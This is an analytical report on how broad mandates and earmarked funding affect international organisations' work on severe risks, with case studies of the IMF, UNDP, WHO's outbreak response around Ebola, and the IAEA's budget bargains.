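The contraction after 2016 matters most for severe-risk work. A body that takes up a danger because its major principal is worried about it may drop the work when the principal stops worrying, even if the danger remains. A new administration has also changed the priorities of the US government's AI testing center.

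### Does the core work shrink?

Liu's figures are shares of job postings, so a gain of 23.7 points for digital work lowers the share of all other work by 23.7 points, even if the organisations do as much of that work as before. An organisation that started with no digital jobs would have to post about 31% more jobs in total to advertise as many other jobs as before. Postings can rise faster than staff numbers for a while, but a 31% increase across dozens of slow-growing organisations is unlikely, so Liu is probably right that some of the new work replaced old work.

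Liu also estimates that the interested organisations each hired an average of 121 additional people for climate work. Liu calculated this by multiplying the rise in climate's share of postings by the usual number of postings. We can't tell from this figure whether the organisations grew by that many people or filled existing openings with climate specialists.

Liu also did not test which subjects lost out after each event, but the longer trends give some indication. Across all the organisations, the share of postings on traditional development work such as poverty reduction has declined while environmental work has grown. The same shift has occurred at the Asian Development Bank, which now calls itself the region's climate bank. The most direct testimony is a complaint from inside the IMF that climate economists were taking the places of macroeconomists. Overall, there is good evidence that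 these organisations take on new work and moderate evidence that it displaces older work.

None of this evidence measures catastrophic risk. Liu's 27 categories include health, energy and defence, but a job preparing for pandemics and a job on diabetes both count as health. If a health agency moved half its outbreak specialists to chronic disease, the dataset would not show the change.

### The dispute over the International Monetary Fund

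Managers can expand an organisation's work considerably without changing its mandate, as they have at the IMF. IMF officials defend work on climate and gender by calling these subjects "macro-critical", meaning they affect the whole economy. For example, a drought can ruin a country's exports and reduce its tax revenue, and an economy produces less if women cannot take paid work. The Fund has set up a Resilience and Sustainability Trust to lend for climate and health problems, and expanded its work on gender and social spending.

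This defence has no obvious limit. Liu quotes an Australian Treasury paper that described the challenge as "knowing when to stop", since virtually everything in an economy can be called relevant to it. AI safety researchers face much the same problem with accumulative risks, because almost any harm can count as a step towards catastrophe.

American officials wanted the Fund to stop expanding into new work sooner than its managers did. When the leadership tried to take up work on vaccines, the United States objected that the subject was too far from the Fund's expertise. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, the Treasury official who doubted that the Fund should be expert on climate, urged it to "focus on macroeconomic issues". The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office examined the scope of the Fund's work in 2024, after repeated American warnings. Scott Bessent's complaint about crowding out came in April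 2025.

The job postings support part of this complaint. Between 2007 and 2024 the environment was the fifth-largest subject in IMF postings, behind taxation and macroeconomic policy, financial regulation, financial stabilisation, and development, so it could plausibly have taken posts from traditional economists. Gender and children together accounted for about 2% of postings or less, too little to crowd out much. These shares are rough because the dataset has just 1,256 IMF postings, about 70 a year.

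The dispute also exposes a difficulty in Liu's theory. The Biden administration wanted international action on climate, so the theory predicts that the Fund would expand into it, and it did. But the same administration then objected. Liu's explanation is that officials pursue the major principal's priorities more aggressively than it wants, while governments would prefer each organisation to keep to its own field. This is believable, and interviewees described similar American warnings to the International Labour Organization about climate work unrelated to labour. But a theory that fits both approval and objection is hard to prove wrong. Managers can't assume that a government concerned about a problem will support every body that takes it up.

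### Money with conditions attached

Donors can also create new work by paying for it. According to the UN's own figures, donors earmarked roughly two-thirds of its funding in 2023. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Navigating Unprecedented Times* gives a slightly lower share, three-fifths. The OECD reports that funding for the UN's development work fell by 9.8% in 2024 to $40.2 billion, with declines in both core and earmarked contributions. At UNDP, money tied to a specific programme or project was still the largest source of funds in 2025.

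Donors have understandable reasons for earmarking their contributions. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) explains that governments want to use an organisation's experts and local contacts without giving up control of the money. Their aims have diverged since the end of the Cold War, which makes it harder to agree on a common programme. Parliaments and auditors at home also want to know what each contribution achieved. Core contributions are pooled, so no government can show that it paid for a particular school or clinic. In a 2024 UN survey, nearly 40% of member states named earmarking as their preferred approach.

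When many donors make such choices separately, the organisation's priorities become the sum of their preferences. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, argues that this gives UN agencies an incentive to go beyond their mandates, because new programmes bring new funds. It lists earmarking among four causes of overlap between humanitarian agencies, along with new crises, longer emergencies and the desire to stay relevant. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, has become more involved in emergencies and now hands out cash during them, although the World Food Programme is the UN's main agency for emergency food. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, concluded from 15 of its assessments that financial incentives also distort how agencies divide resources between functions such as policy advice and direct services. At a June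 2026 discussion reported by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), Angela Heucher cited research showing that earmarking also weakens recipient countries' ownership of projects.

UNDP's climate work began with such money. From the early 1990s it was one of three agencies with access to the Global Environment Facility, a fund through which richer countries pay for environmental projects in poorer ones. When Malloch-Brown cut environmental posts, the projects this fund paid for survived because he was content to let them continue as long as they cost UNDP nothing. Earmarks can therefore protect work that an organisation's head considers unimportant, which makes them attractive to anyone trying to protect catastrophe prevention. But the unit had little influence on the rest of UNDP, and staff designed as many projects as they could to win the fund's approval. UNDP's evaluators later criticised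 the habit of "going after available money". The fund remains important to UNDP, giving it $372 million in 2025.

Liu found no such effect across a larger group. Using 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, Liu tested whether organisations that received more climate money did more climate hiring in the following year. The test covered the 90 organisations that appeared in both the funding and hiring data. None of four measures of climate funding predicted an increase, and one predicted a slight decrease. Looking two or three years ahead made no difference. Liu concludes that managers often act before funders do, using the budget they already have.

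Liu's result contradicts the history of UNDP less than it seems to. An agency may advertise a job in the same year that a donor commits the money, and a test of the following year's hiring would miss it. Managers may also expand in the hope of attracting a grant. The result does show that earmarks are not the main explanation for the general move into climate work. Liu also notes that some organisations attract more money after expanding and others don't, but leaves open why. The claim that a broader mandate wins stronger backing depends on the answer.

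### What earmarking costs

Heinzel and colleagues did the best quantitative study of earmarking and performance. They compared 7,571 projects, with and without earmarked funds, that the World Bank and four other development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020. Evaluators had scored how well each lender designed and supervised its projects, and the researchers put these scores on a scale from 1 to 6. World Bank projects with earmarked funds scored about 0.06 points lower than those without, after the researchers allowed for country, sector, year, project size and whether the project was a pilot. The earmarked projects also cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise.

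Heinzel and colleagues' explanation is that staff have to raise the money, manage relations with each donor and write separate reports, which leaves less time for the project itself. Small grants make this worse. In 2023, more than 60% of government grants to UN bodies were below $1 million, according to the UN's mandate review.

Donors might also choose politically attractive projects that would have gone badly however they were funded. To check this, the researchers estimated the effect of earmarking from differences in how much donors favour each type of World Bank loan. They again found worse performance and higher costs.

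A loss of 0.06 points on a six-point scale is small, and it applies to the World Bank's own work. The researchers found no reliable difference in whether projects achieved their goals. When they analysed the five lenders separately, only the World Bank and the African Development Bank had statistically significant losses, and the estimate for the International Fund for Agricultural Development was slightly positive. But comparing projects misses any burden on the whole organisation, such as the time its leaders spend courting donors, so the full loss may be larger.

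Since 1990, core funding has stayed roughly stable and earmarked money has mostly come on top of it. Whether the extra supervision is worth its cost therefore depends on what donors would otherwise have done. Earmarking wastes staff time if they would have given the same sum without conditions, but if they would have given nothing, an earmark for outbreak detection, like those the World Health Organization receives, may fund work that would not otherwise happen, even after the cost of the reports.

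## Outbreak response inside a broad health agency: the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) helps countries prepare for pandemics, but it also works on cancer, childbirth, smoking and the training of nurses. In May 2013 its member states approved a budget that halved the money for responding to outbreaks. Within a year Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It became the largest Ebola epidemic on record, and WHO reacted slowly. These events suggest that WHO's broad mandate diluted its attention to outbreaks, though the budget figures and the timing of the staff cuts make this less clear.

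### A mandate that covers all of health

WHO's constitution, which took effect in 1948, sets the objective of "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health" and defines health to include mental and social well-being. A few of the 22 functions it lists concern epidemics and emergencies, while others concern nutrition, housing, mental health and the teaching of medicine.

WHO's work therefore grew without member states having to broaden its mandate. In its early decades WHO was best known for campaigns against infections such as malaria, yaws and smallpox. In 1978 a conference at Alma-Ata, in the Soviet Union, made basic health care for everyone a central goal, and in 2003 member states adopted a treaty on tobacco. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Draft Proposed Programme Budget 2014–2015* (2012) divides the technical work into five categories: infectious diseases,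 chronic diseases, health at each stage of life, health systems, and preparedness, surveillance and response.

WHO had good reasons for this spread. Chronic illnesses such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes cause most of the world's deaths, and experts thought WHO had long spent too little on them, according to Scientific American's *World Health Agency Gets a Grip on Its Budget*. But an agency that divides its money according to current deaths will spend little on preparing for a future pandemic.

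### The budget for 2014–15

WHO's two-year budget for "outbreak and crisis response" fell by 51%, from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. The budget for chronic diseases rose by $54 million to $318 million. WHO's total budget barely changed, so the share for outbreak and crisis response fell from about 12% to 5.7%. The later share comes from *WHO's Programme Budget 2014-15*, a presentation by the Pan American Health Organization, which is also WHO's office for the Americas.

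WHO's secretariat proposed the cut and member states approved it. Devex's *WHO proposed budget ups and downs* said the reason was unclear, but noted that the secretariat had described emergencies as unpredictable external events. Officials may have expected to raise money from donors when an emergency came, since they expected voluntary contributions to cover about 77% of the whole budget. Some public-health experts were worried even then, because China had an outbreak of H7N9 flu and a new coronavirus was circulating in the Middle East.

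The budget for chronic disease rose by $54 million, less than a quarter of the $241 million that outbreak and crisis response lost, so most of the lost money cannot have gone there. Some of the drop may also come from accounting, because officials built the new budget mainly by sorting past spending into new categories, according to the WHO Regional Office for Europe. Preparedness and surveillance had a separate $287 million, so the cut did not apply to all of WHO's work on epidemics.

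These categories can be misleading. In Africa, preparedness, surveillance and response received 45% of the region's $1.12 billion budget, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Implementation of the WHO Programme Budget 2014-2015* (2014). Most of that went to polio eradication, which took up 36% of the regional budget. Outbreak and crisis response took up 4%, leaving about 5% for all other preparedness and surveillance.

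By then, budget cuts between 2011 and 2013 had considerably reduced the African office's core team for outbreaks and emergencies, leaving fewer than 10 people for the whole region. The 2014–15 budget did not cause these losses, because it took effect only in January 2014.

### What the Ebola panel found

The figures on African staff come from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts whom WHO's Director-General appointed after the Executive Board asked for an inquiry. The panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's formal alert at the time. WHO called Ebola an "unprecedented outbreak" at a press conference in April 2014, but the Director-General did not declare the emergency until 8 August.

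Experienced staff at headquarters and in the African office had sent early warnings. Either the warnings never reached senior leaders or the leaders did not recognise their seriousness. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières also raised the alarm. According to the panel, WHO's leaders seem to have hoped they could manage the crisis through good diplomacy.

The leaders had several reasons to hesitate. Some national authorities denied that they had cases, and the data were poor. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small. An emergency declaration could damage the affected countries' trade, and critics had attacked WHO for declaring one over H1N1 flu in 2009. The panel also said WHO had a "technical, normative culture", meaning that its staff were used to writing guidance rather than running large operations or challenging governments.

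WHO also had little money it could move quickly. Less than a quarter of its budget came from assessed contributions, the dues that member states must pay, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. It had no core funds for emergency response. Governments had held their dues flat for years, and WHO's money had lost a third of its purchasing power since 2000. Even after Ebola, the World Health Assembly, in which all member states vote, declined in May 2015 to raise dues by 5%.

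Member states had also failed in their own duties. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, require countries to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. By November 2014, only 64 countries had told WHO that they met this standard. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported. More than 40 countries also imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which gave governments a reason to hide future outbreaks.

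### How much of the failure came from breadth

The panel described competing demands from other emergencies, including avian flu, polio, and the wars in Syria and South Sudan. It did not blame WHO's work on chronic disease or health systems. WHO responded to more than 40 graded emergencies in 2013 and 2014, six of them at the highest grade. At least some of the pressure on emergency staff therefore came from other emergency work.

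The budget squeeze after the 2008 financial crisis is a better explanation for the staff losses, but it does not explain why managers chose to cut emergency posts. A body that did only outbreak work would also have shrunk, but WHO had other programmes that its managers could protect at the expense of outbreak teams. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the independent committee overseeing WHO's emergency work has since concluded that the agency gave emergency functions lower priority after 2008. WHO's broad mandate probably made the squeeze worse for outbreak response than for the rest of the agency.

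Earmarking and WHO's regional structure slowed the response further. The governments of each region nominate their own regional director, so headquarters has limited control over regional staff. Country offices told the panel that headquarters and regional offices had sent emergency funds late or not at all. The panel proposed that in the most serious emergencies, regional emergency teams report to a central head of operations instead of the regional director.

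Political caution best explains why WHO declared the emergency late. A declaration costs WHO almost nothing, and its own staff had already warned it, so a larger outbreak budget might not have led to an earlier declaration. WHO's broad mandate may still have contributed to the delay indirectly. WHO needs the cooperation of health ministries for vaccination, maternity care and nearly everything else it does, which gives its officials a reason not to contradict the ministries. But an agency devoted to outbreaks might have been cautious too, because it would need the same ministries' permission to send in its teams.

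### Country offices and trust

One argument for keeping outbreak response in a broad agency is that WHO already has offices in the affected countries, contacts in their health ministries and experts in many fields. The Ebola panel considered a separate emergency agency and rejected it. Based on the history of bodies such as the Global Fund and UNAIDS, the panel estimated that a new agency would take one to two years to set up. It would cost at least $100 million to establish and at least another $100 million a year in overheads, before any spending on programmes. It would still depend on WHO for technical expertise.

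The West African epidemic only partly supports this argument, because WHO's good relations with ministries gave it access but did not produce an early response. Officials in the three worst-affected countries told the panel that they respected WHO's technical work and felt well supported. However, nongovernmental organisations complained that WHO was sometimes too close to governments, and that as a result the public and its partners did not get information in time. The offices also had almost no money for any activities.

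WHO also did not make good use of its wider expertise at first. Traditional burials were spreading the virus, and many people distrusted the authorities, so health workers needed the help of local leaders. WHO had long experience of health promotion and working with communities, so the panel was surprised that it took until August or September 2014 to recognise that community work had to accompany surveillance and treatment. WHO did better on research, helping to speed up vaccine development and leading trials of candidate vaccines.

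Nigeria had more success with staff from another programme. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Nigerian officials set up a command centre modelled on the one for polio and brought in staff from the polio campaign, which WHO helped to run. The outbreak ended that October after 20 cases. The polio staff resemble the laboratory in the staff-day illustration, which tracks seasonal flu and can also spot a new virus. But health workers fight both polio and Ebola by finding cases and visiting people at home. A tobacco-control unit would have been much less useful, so the case supports adding closely related work rather than breadth in general.

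### The Health Emergencies Programme

In 2016 member states kept outbreak response inside WHO but gave it a more separate structure, the WHO Health Emergencies Programme, and created an independent committee to oversee it. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the committee's account of the original design, which included "one clear line of authority, one workforce, one budget". The programme's head was to rank as a deputy director-general so that nobody could sideline emergency work.

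The World Health Assembly had already agreed in 2015 to set up a contingency fund with a target of $100 million. The Director-General can release this money at the start of an outbreak without waiting for donors to answer an appeal. Medicus Mundi Switzerland's *Who should finance WHO's work on emergencies?* put the programme's core needs at about a further $300 million a year.

WHO now budgets for emergencies in two places. Its base budget funds permanent work such as preparedness and detection. A separate line, emergency operations and appeals, funds the response to particular crises, and officials raise it as crises occur. The line starts at an estimated $1 billion, which the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Executive summary of the draft Proposed programme budget 2026–2027* (2024) describes as unchanged from previous budgets. By March 2025, officials had raised the 2024–25 figure to $2.757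 billion.

### Emergency funding before and after COVID-19

WHO's members approved much more money for permanent emergency work in the years after Ebola. The base budget for this work rose from $554 million in 2018–19, or 16% of the total, to $889 million in 2020–21, or 24%. WHO reorganised its budget categories after 2018–19, so the comparison between these two budgets is approximate. Members approved the 2020–21 budget in May 2019, before COVID-19. In 2024–25 emergency work had $1,214 million, still 24% of the total.

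The approved budget is only a plan, and WHO still has to raise most of the money. During the first two years of the pandemic, dues covered only 16% of the approved budget, according to WHO. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) gives the funding that each part of the base budget had received by March 2025:

| Part of the 2024–25 base budget | Approved | Funded |
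|---|---|---|
| Access to health care | $1,966 million | 102% |
| Protection from health emergencies | $1,214 million | 60% |
| Healthier living conditions and habits | $438 million | 75% |
| Management, data and country support | $1,350 million | 83% |

Emergency work therefore had 24% of the approved base budget but only about 16% of the money received. Donors had earmarked large sums for particular diseases and health systems. WHO used its flexible money to fill part of the gap but did not have enough to close it. Work to help countries prepare for emergencies was only 50% funded.

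The separate budget line for current crises had received $1,578 million by the same date, more than twice as much as permanent emergency work. We would expect this if donors prefer relief to preparedness. However, the money covered about 57% of the needs WHO had identified for crisis operations, no higher a share than for permanent emergency work.

Much of this crisis money also has little to do with pandemics. Ramakrishnan reports that war and its effects on health dominated the World Health Assembly's discussion of emergencies in May 2026, even though outbreaks of Ebola and hantavirus were under way. Total emergency spending can therefore rise while spending on catastrophic outbreaks stays flat or falls. Some critics also see WHO's emergency operations as overreach. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* argues that reformers must confront WHO's expanding operational role.

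### The American withdrawal and the cuts of 2026–27

On 20 January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, WHO's largest contributor, would leave. The US government immediately ended several funding agreements, and WHO lost $259 million in unspent voluntary contributions. Crisis operations accounted for $100 million (39%) of this loss but only about 21% of WHO's total funding. WHO also stopped counting on unpaid American dues, which cut the dues it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million. The United States did not attend the 2026 Assembly, where members suspended its voting rights for 2027 over unpaid dues, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. Argentina has also withdrawn.

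Member states approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27 and raised their dues by 20%. The new budget is about 15% smaller than the one for 2024–25. Officials often call it a 21% cut because they compare it with an earlier proposal of $5.3 billion. Headquarters lost 23% and the regional offices 14% or 15%, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025).

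Available figures suggest that WHO's emergency work lost about the same share of its staff as WHO as a whole. The emergency workforce has shrunk by 23%, according to the oversight committee's 2026 report. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026* reports that WHO expected to lose about 25% of the 9,457 staff it had in December 2024, a 15-year peak. But the two figures may cover different periods. WHO had lost only 9.4% of its staff by December 2025, so if the committee's figure describes that date, emergency teams had lost a much larger share than the rest of the organization. The 23% and 25% figures exclude consultants, of whom WHO hired more than 8,000 in 2024.

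Two regional budgets also show roughly proportional cuts. PAHO, which serves WHO but sets its own budget, proposed to cut preparedness by 5.9%, from $77.8 million to $73.2 million (*Prevention, mitigation, preparedness, and readiness to respond to health emergencies*), and detection and response by 7.2%, from $29.0 million to $26.9 million (*Rapid detection and response*). Together these two areas would lose 6.3%, compared with 5.4% for all of PAHO's base programmes. The WHO Regional Office for the Eastern Mediterranean's *Programme budget 2026–2027* appears to keep the emergencies programme at 15% of flexible funds.

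The approved budgets so far show no sign of a cut like the one in 2013, although a similar financial squeeze is under way. The shortfall is worse for responding to new crises. In May 2026 the base budget was short by $420 million, or 10%, while crisis operations were short by $553 million. That is about 28% of the roughly $2 billion planned for crisis operations and polio together, so the percentage for crisis operations alone must be higher.

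The contingency fund is also short of money. WHO released $29.4 million from it in 2025 for 24 emergencies but received only $10.6 million to refill it. By 7 April 2026 it held $17.6 million, less than a fifth of its target. A new Ebola emergency began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo the following month.

WHO has also weakened the structure it created in 2016. The head of the emergencies programme now ranks as an assistant director-general and no longer sits permanently in the group where the Director-General and regional directors meet. The oversight committee called the change in rank "a substantial erosion of the position's institutional authority". Regional directors now have more authority over staff, budgets and decisions in emergency operations. These changes leave the programme's formal budget intact, so they can't be detected from spending alone.

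### The pandemic agreement

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. It is not yet in force because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products companies develop from them. In November 2026 negotiators again committed to finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

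Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, they would get fast and fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that at a September meeting governments still had not agreed on how to define such a pathogen or what countries must do when they detect one. But delegates said their positions were getting closer.

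Countries have less reason to share a new virus if the vaccines will go to richer countries first. The travel restrictions during Ebola created a similar problem by punishing countries that reported cases. WHO may therefore need to work on fair access to medicines to get the samples and early warnings its outbreak work depends on, even if access seems like a distraction from spotting the next pandemic.

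## Trading new tasks for political support: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Bargains like the proposed exchange of virus samples for vaccines are the strongest general argument for a broad mandate, because a package of tasks can win a majority that none of the tasks could win alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long depended on such a package. It inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and it helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming.

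### How a package wins votes

Suppose 100 governments are deciding whether to create a new body, and each has one vote. Thirty-five want it to carry out inspections, 40 want it to provide development aid, and 25 want neither. A proposal for inspections alone loses by 65 votes to 35, and a proposal for aid alone loses by 60 to 40. If the supporters of each task vote for a body that does both, it wins by 75 to 25. Political scientists call this vote trading, or logrolling. The new body may spend only half its budget on inspections, but the governments would not have created it to do inspections alone.

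The trade works only if both groups prefer the package to having no body at all. If each task costs every government 1 unit, a government that wants one of the two tasks will support the package when that task is worth more than 2 units to it. With 75 such governments and 25 that want neither task, the package passes by 75 to 25. If the supporters value their own task at 3, they gain 1 each and the opponents lose 2 each, for a net gain of 25. If they value it at 2.5, the package still passes, but the supporters gain 37.5 in total while the opponents lose 50, so majority support doesn't prove that a package is worth its cost.

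There is also no reason to trade if inspections could have passed by themselves. With 55 supporters, inspections would not need the votes that aid brings in, and the aid might compete with them for staff. The founding vote does not settle later budgets either. Once the body exists, each group may try to save money on the other's task, so both have a reason to insist that the two budgets grow together.

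### Independence and outside allies

A body with enough votes to exist may still do its job badly. In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) argues that governments create international organisations for shared purposes but later interfere with them to serve national interests. If so, organisations should do better when their own officials set the agenda, when no single government can block a decision, and when some of their money comes from sources other than governments.

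Lall tested this on 54 institutions, using performance ratings from five donor governments and MOPAN. Being one standard deviation more independent in practice was associated with a rise from the middle of the ratings to the 74th percentile. The same difference in the independence promised by an institution's written rules was associated with a rise only to the 52nd percentile.

Lall also controlled for breadth, counting the subjects in which each institution was substantially involved, from one to three. Broader institutions did slightly better in three of the six sets of ratings and slightly worse in the other three, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When Lall combined the ratings, each extra subject was associated with a small drop in performance, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a moderate drop to a small rise. This is weak evidence against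 the claim that breadth harms an organisation overall. We can learn little about dilution from it, because an organisation can neglect one task and still get a good overall rating.

Independence in practice came partly from outside allies, such as charities, companies and other international bodies that share an organisation's work. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, an earlier article covering 53 organisations, Lall explains that these allies can lobby governments at home, publicise interference and supply money. They do so only if the partnership involves real work, they want the same things as the organisation, and they have enough resources to make a difference.

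Lall illustrates this with two UN food agencies of similar size. The Food and Agriculture Organization has strong formal independence, but in practice member states dominate its policymaking. Lall found that 58% of its partnerships were purely symbolic. The World Food Programme worked with about 1,250 nongovernmental organisations that helped it hand out food. The United States long opposed buying that food near where people needed it because American farmers benefited from supplying it. According to a World Food Programme official, lobbying by charities such as CARE and Save the Children helped change the American position.

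The comparison is weaker because the World Food Programme may have won allies through visible success, since meals are easy to count. Lall accepts that partners improve performance and that good performance also attracts partners. A body that prevents nuclear war would find it harder to show its success. A broader mandate could bring it new allies, but Lall's conditions suggest that they would defend the work they care about. A cancer charity has a reason to protect the IAEA's radiotherapy projects but much less reason to lobby for inspections.

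### Two jobs and two groups of supporters

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 under a statute that gave it two jobs, to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure that the help it provides does not serve any military purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly enlarged the second job. *Alternate Funding Sources for the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2012), from the American national laboratory PNNL, describes the exchange at the treaty's core, in which countries have a right to peaceful nuclear technology as long as they place it under the agency's safeguards. These safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the agency's staff use to track nuclear material.

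The agency's aid programme, technical cooperation, provides training, equipment and advice, mostly to developing countries. Richer countries have tended to press for more inspections. In January 2003, for example, a British minister told Parliament that the UK welcomed a proposed budget increase, including much more money for safeguards (Hansard, *International Atomic Energy Agency*).

The agency funds inspections and technical cooperation differently. Member states must pay dues into the regular budget, which funds most of the inspections and the staff who manage technical cooperation. The cooperation projects themselves depend mainly on voluntary contributions to a separate fund, for which member states agree a target each year. Developing countries must therefore help pay for inspections, while richer countries' contributions to aid projects are voluntary. To reduce this imbalance, the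 agency "shields" poorer countries from part of the cost of safeguards.

*What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016) reports that for most of the previous thirty years, member states let the IAEA's regular budget rise only in line with inflation. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, calls the link between spending on safeguards and on technical cooperation "stultifying". He thinks it comes from an old argument about what the agency is for, and that both sides will have to compromise to end it.

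### The budget deal of 2003

The clearest example of the bargain is the budget increase that the agency's 35-member Board of Governors agreed to in July 2003. The secretariat wanted considerably more money for inspections, but members could not reach a consensus. Two ambassadors then led months of talks and proposed a package in the IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003). They said that a deal acceptable to everyone required negotiating several issues besides the regular budget.

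The package gave verification, the programme that includes inspections, the largest increase by far. The table shows the regular budget in millions of dollars, at 2003 prices. The 2007 figures were plans that the Board still had to confirm.

| Programme | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 (planned) | Change, 2003–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 89.3 | 100.4 | 108.7 | +21.7% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 20.8 | 22.0 | 22.3 | +7.2% |
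| Health, food and environment | 27.8 | 28.9 | 30.0 | +8.2% |
| Nuclear power and science | 23.3 | 23.7 | 24.0 | +2.9% |
| Managing technical cooperation | 15.2 | 15.5 | 15.6 | +2.3% |
| Administration and information | 68.6 | 69.5 | 69.5 | +1.3% |
| Total | 245.0 | 260.0 | 270.1 | +10.2% |

Supporters of development work got several things in return. The agreement required an "appropriate balance" between promotion and the agency's other activities. From 2005, negotiators would base the target for technical cooperation on changes in the regular budget, so aid would be likely to rise with it. The package also suspended a charge on countries that received projects and gave countries in arrears ten years to pay instead of five. It postponed the end of shielding by at least two years, and by two more for the better-off members of the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries.

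With these concessions, each extra dollar for verification by 2007 would come with 29 cents for the rest of the regular budget. If the $74.75 million target for technical cooperation also rose by 10.2%, that would add another 39 cents. By our estimate, supporters of inspections thus had to accept about $1.70 of new spending, some of it voluntary, for every dollar they wanted. They also had to wait until 2007 for the plan to reach the $108.5 million that the secretariat had requested for verification in 2004.

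It is harder to tell whether the package caused the increase. North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, inspectors had recently been back in Iraq, and Iran's nuclear programme was under investigation. These crises probably made some governments want to spend more on inspections. The package helps explain why the others agreed, since they could have insisted on keeping the budget unchanged. In the IAEA's *Statement to the Board of Governors*, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, welcomed the first budget in a decade and a half to be based on "real needs".

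Strong US backing did not bring a comparable increase a few years later. Barack Obama had promised during his presidential campaign to double the agency's budget over four years, which would require growth of about 19% a year. The United States led the push for more money in 2010, and its spokeswoman was extremely happy with growth of 2.7%, according to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*.

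### Tasks added after disasters

Governments also broadened the agency's work after emergencies. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. That September, governments adopted two treaties at the IAEA, one requiring countries to report such accidents quickly and the other arranging help for those affected. The agency relays the reports and coordinates the help. It now runs a centre for nuclear emergencies, and its regular budget for 2026 includes €5.1 million for preparedness and response.

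Accident response was close to the agency's existing skills, but it did not prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A nuclear accident and a secret weapons programme are different dangers, even if both involve reactors. The new task therefore increased the agency's total work on severe risks without necessarily helping its inspectors.

The Fukushima accident shows how emergency response can compete with the agency's other work. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 damaged the Japanese nuclear plant, the agency staffed its emergency centre around the clock for 54 days. It moved about 200 people from their normal work, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. A small body devoted only to accidents would not have had that many other staff to reassign. But the agency had no reserve for such an emergency, so the response used up all the uncommitted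 money in the 2012 safety and security budget, and managers had to transfer more from other programmes.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 added a third danger, that terrorists might steal nuclear material or attack a plant. The agency drew up a $32-million-a-year plan to help countries protect their sites and recover lost radioactive sources. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency asked member states to fund it. The United States, Britain, Japan and others soon pledged money. In 2002 the agency spent only $650,000 from its regular budget on nuclear security, about 2% of the plan's annual cost.

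Voluntary contributions let the agency start quickly while its regular budget stayed flat. Funding the plan from the regular budget would have forced member states to cut other programmes or raise everyone's dues, and supporters of development work could have asked for more aid in return. Donors who cared about terrorism could avoid that dispute by paying for the work themselves. Even the 2003 deal added only two regular posts for nuclear security.

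Voluntary funding was a temporary solution, but it lasted. In June 2009 ElBaradei warned that the danger of nuclear terrorism would grow unless the agency dealt with the "highly inadequate staffing and funding" of its security work, the UN News Centre reported. Findlay argues that voluntary money fills gaps but distorts the agency's planning and priorities. In May 2026 the EU told the agency's budget committee that nuclear security was still "overly reliant" on voluntary money.

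### Regular and voluntary money in 2026

The agency's newer programmes are mostly about health and food. Rays of Hope supports cancer care, and Atoms4Food, a joint initiative with the Food and Agriculture Organization, uses nuclear techniques to improve food supplies. ZODIAC helps laboratories detect diseases that spread from animals to people. The agency has gained 20 member states in ten years, bringing the total to 180, and many want this kind of help.

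The table uses *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) to compare these subjects with inspections and security. It gives planned resources for 2026 in millions of euros, including investment in buildings and equipment. The second column is money the agency still had to raise, and the third is the funding it expected for technical cooperation, nearly all of it voluntary.

| Area | Regular budget | Other voluntary money sought | Technical cooperation projects | Total |
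|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 172.4 | 51.3 | 0 | 223.7 |
| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 43.0 | 0 | 50.3 |
| Nuclear safety | 35.7 | 19.0 | 34.1 | 88.8 |
| Human health | 10.0 | 4.5 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| Food and agriculture | 13.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 46.3 |
| Everything else | 203.2 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 300.1 |
| Total | 442.1 | 187.6 | 129.1 | 758.9 |

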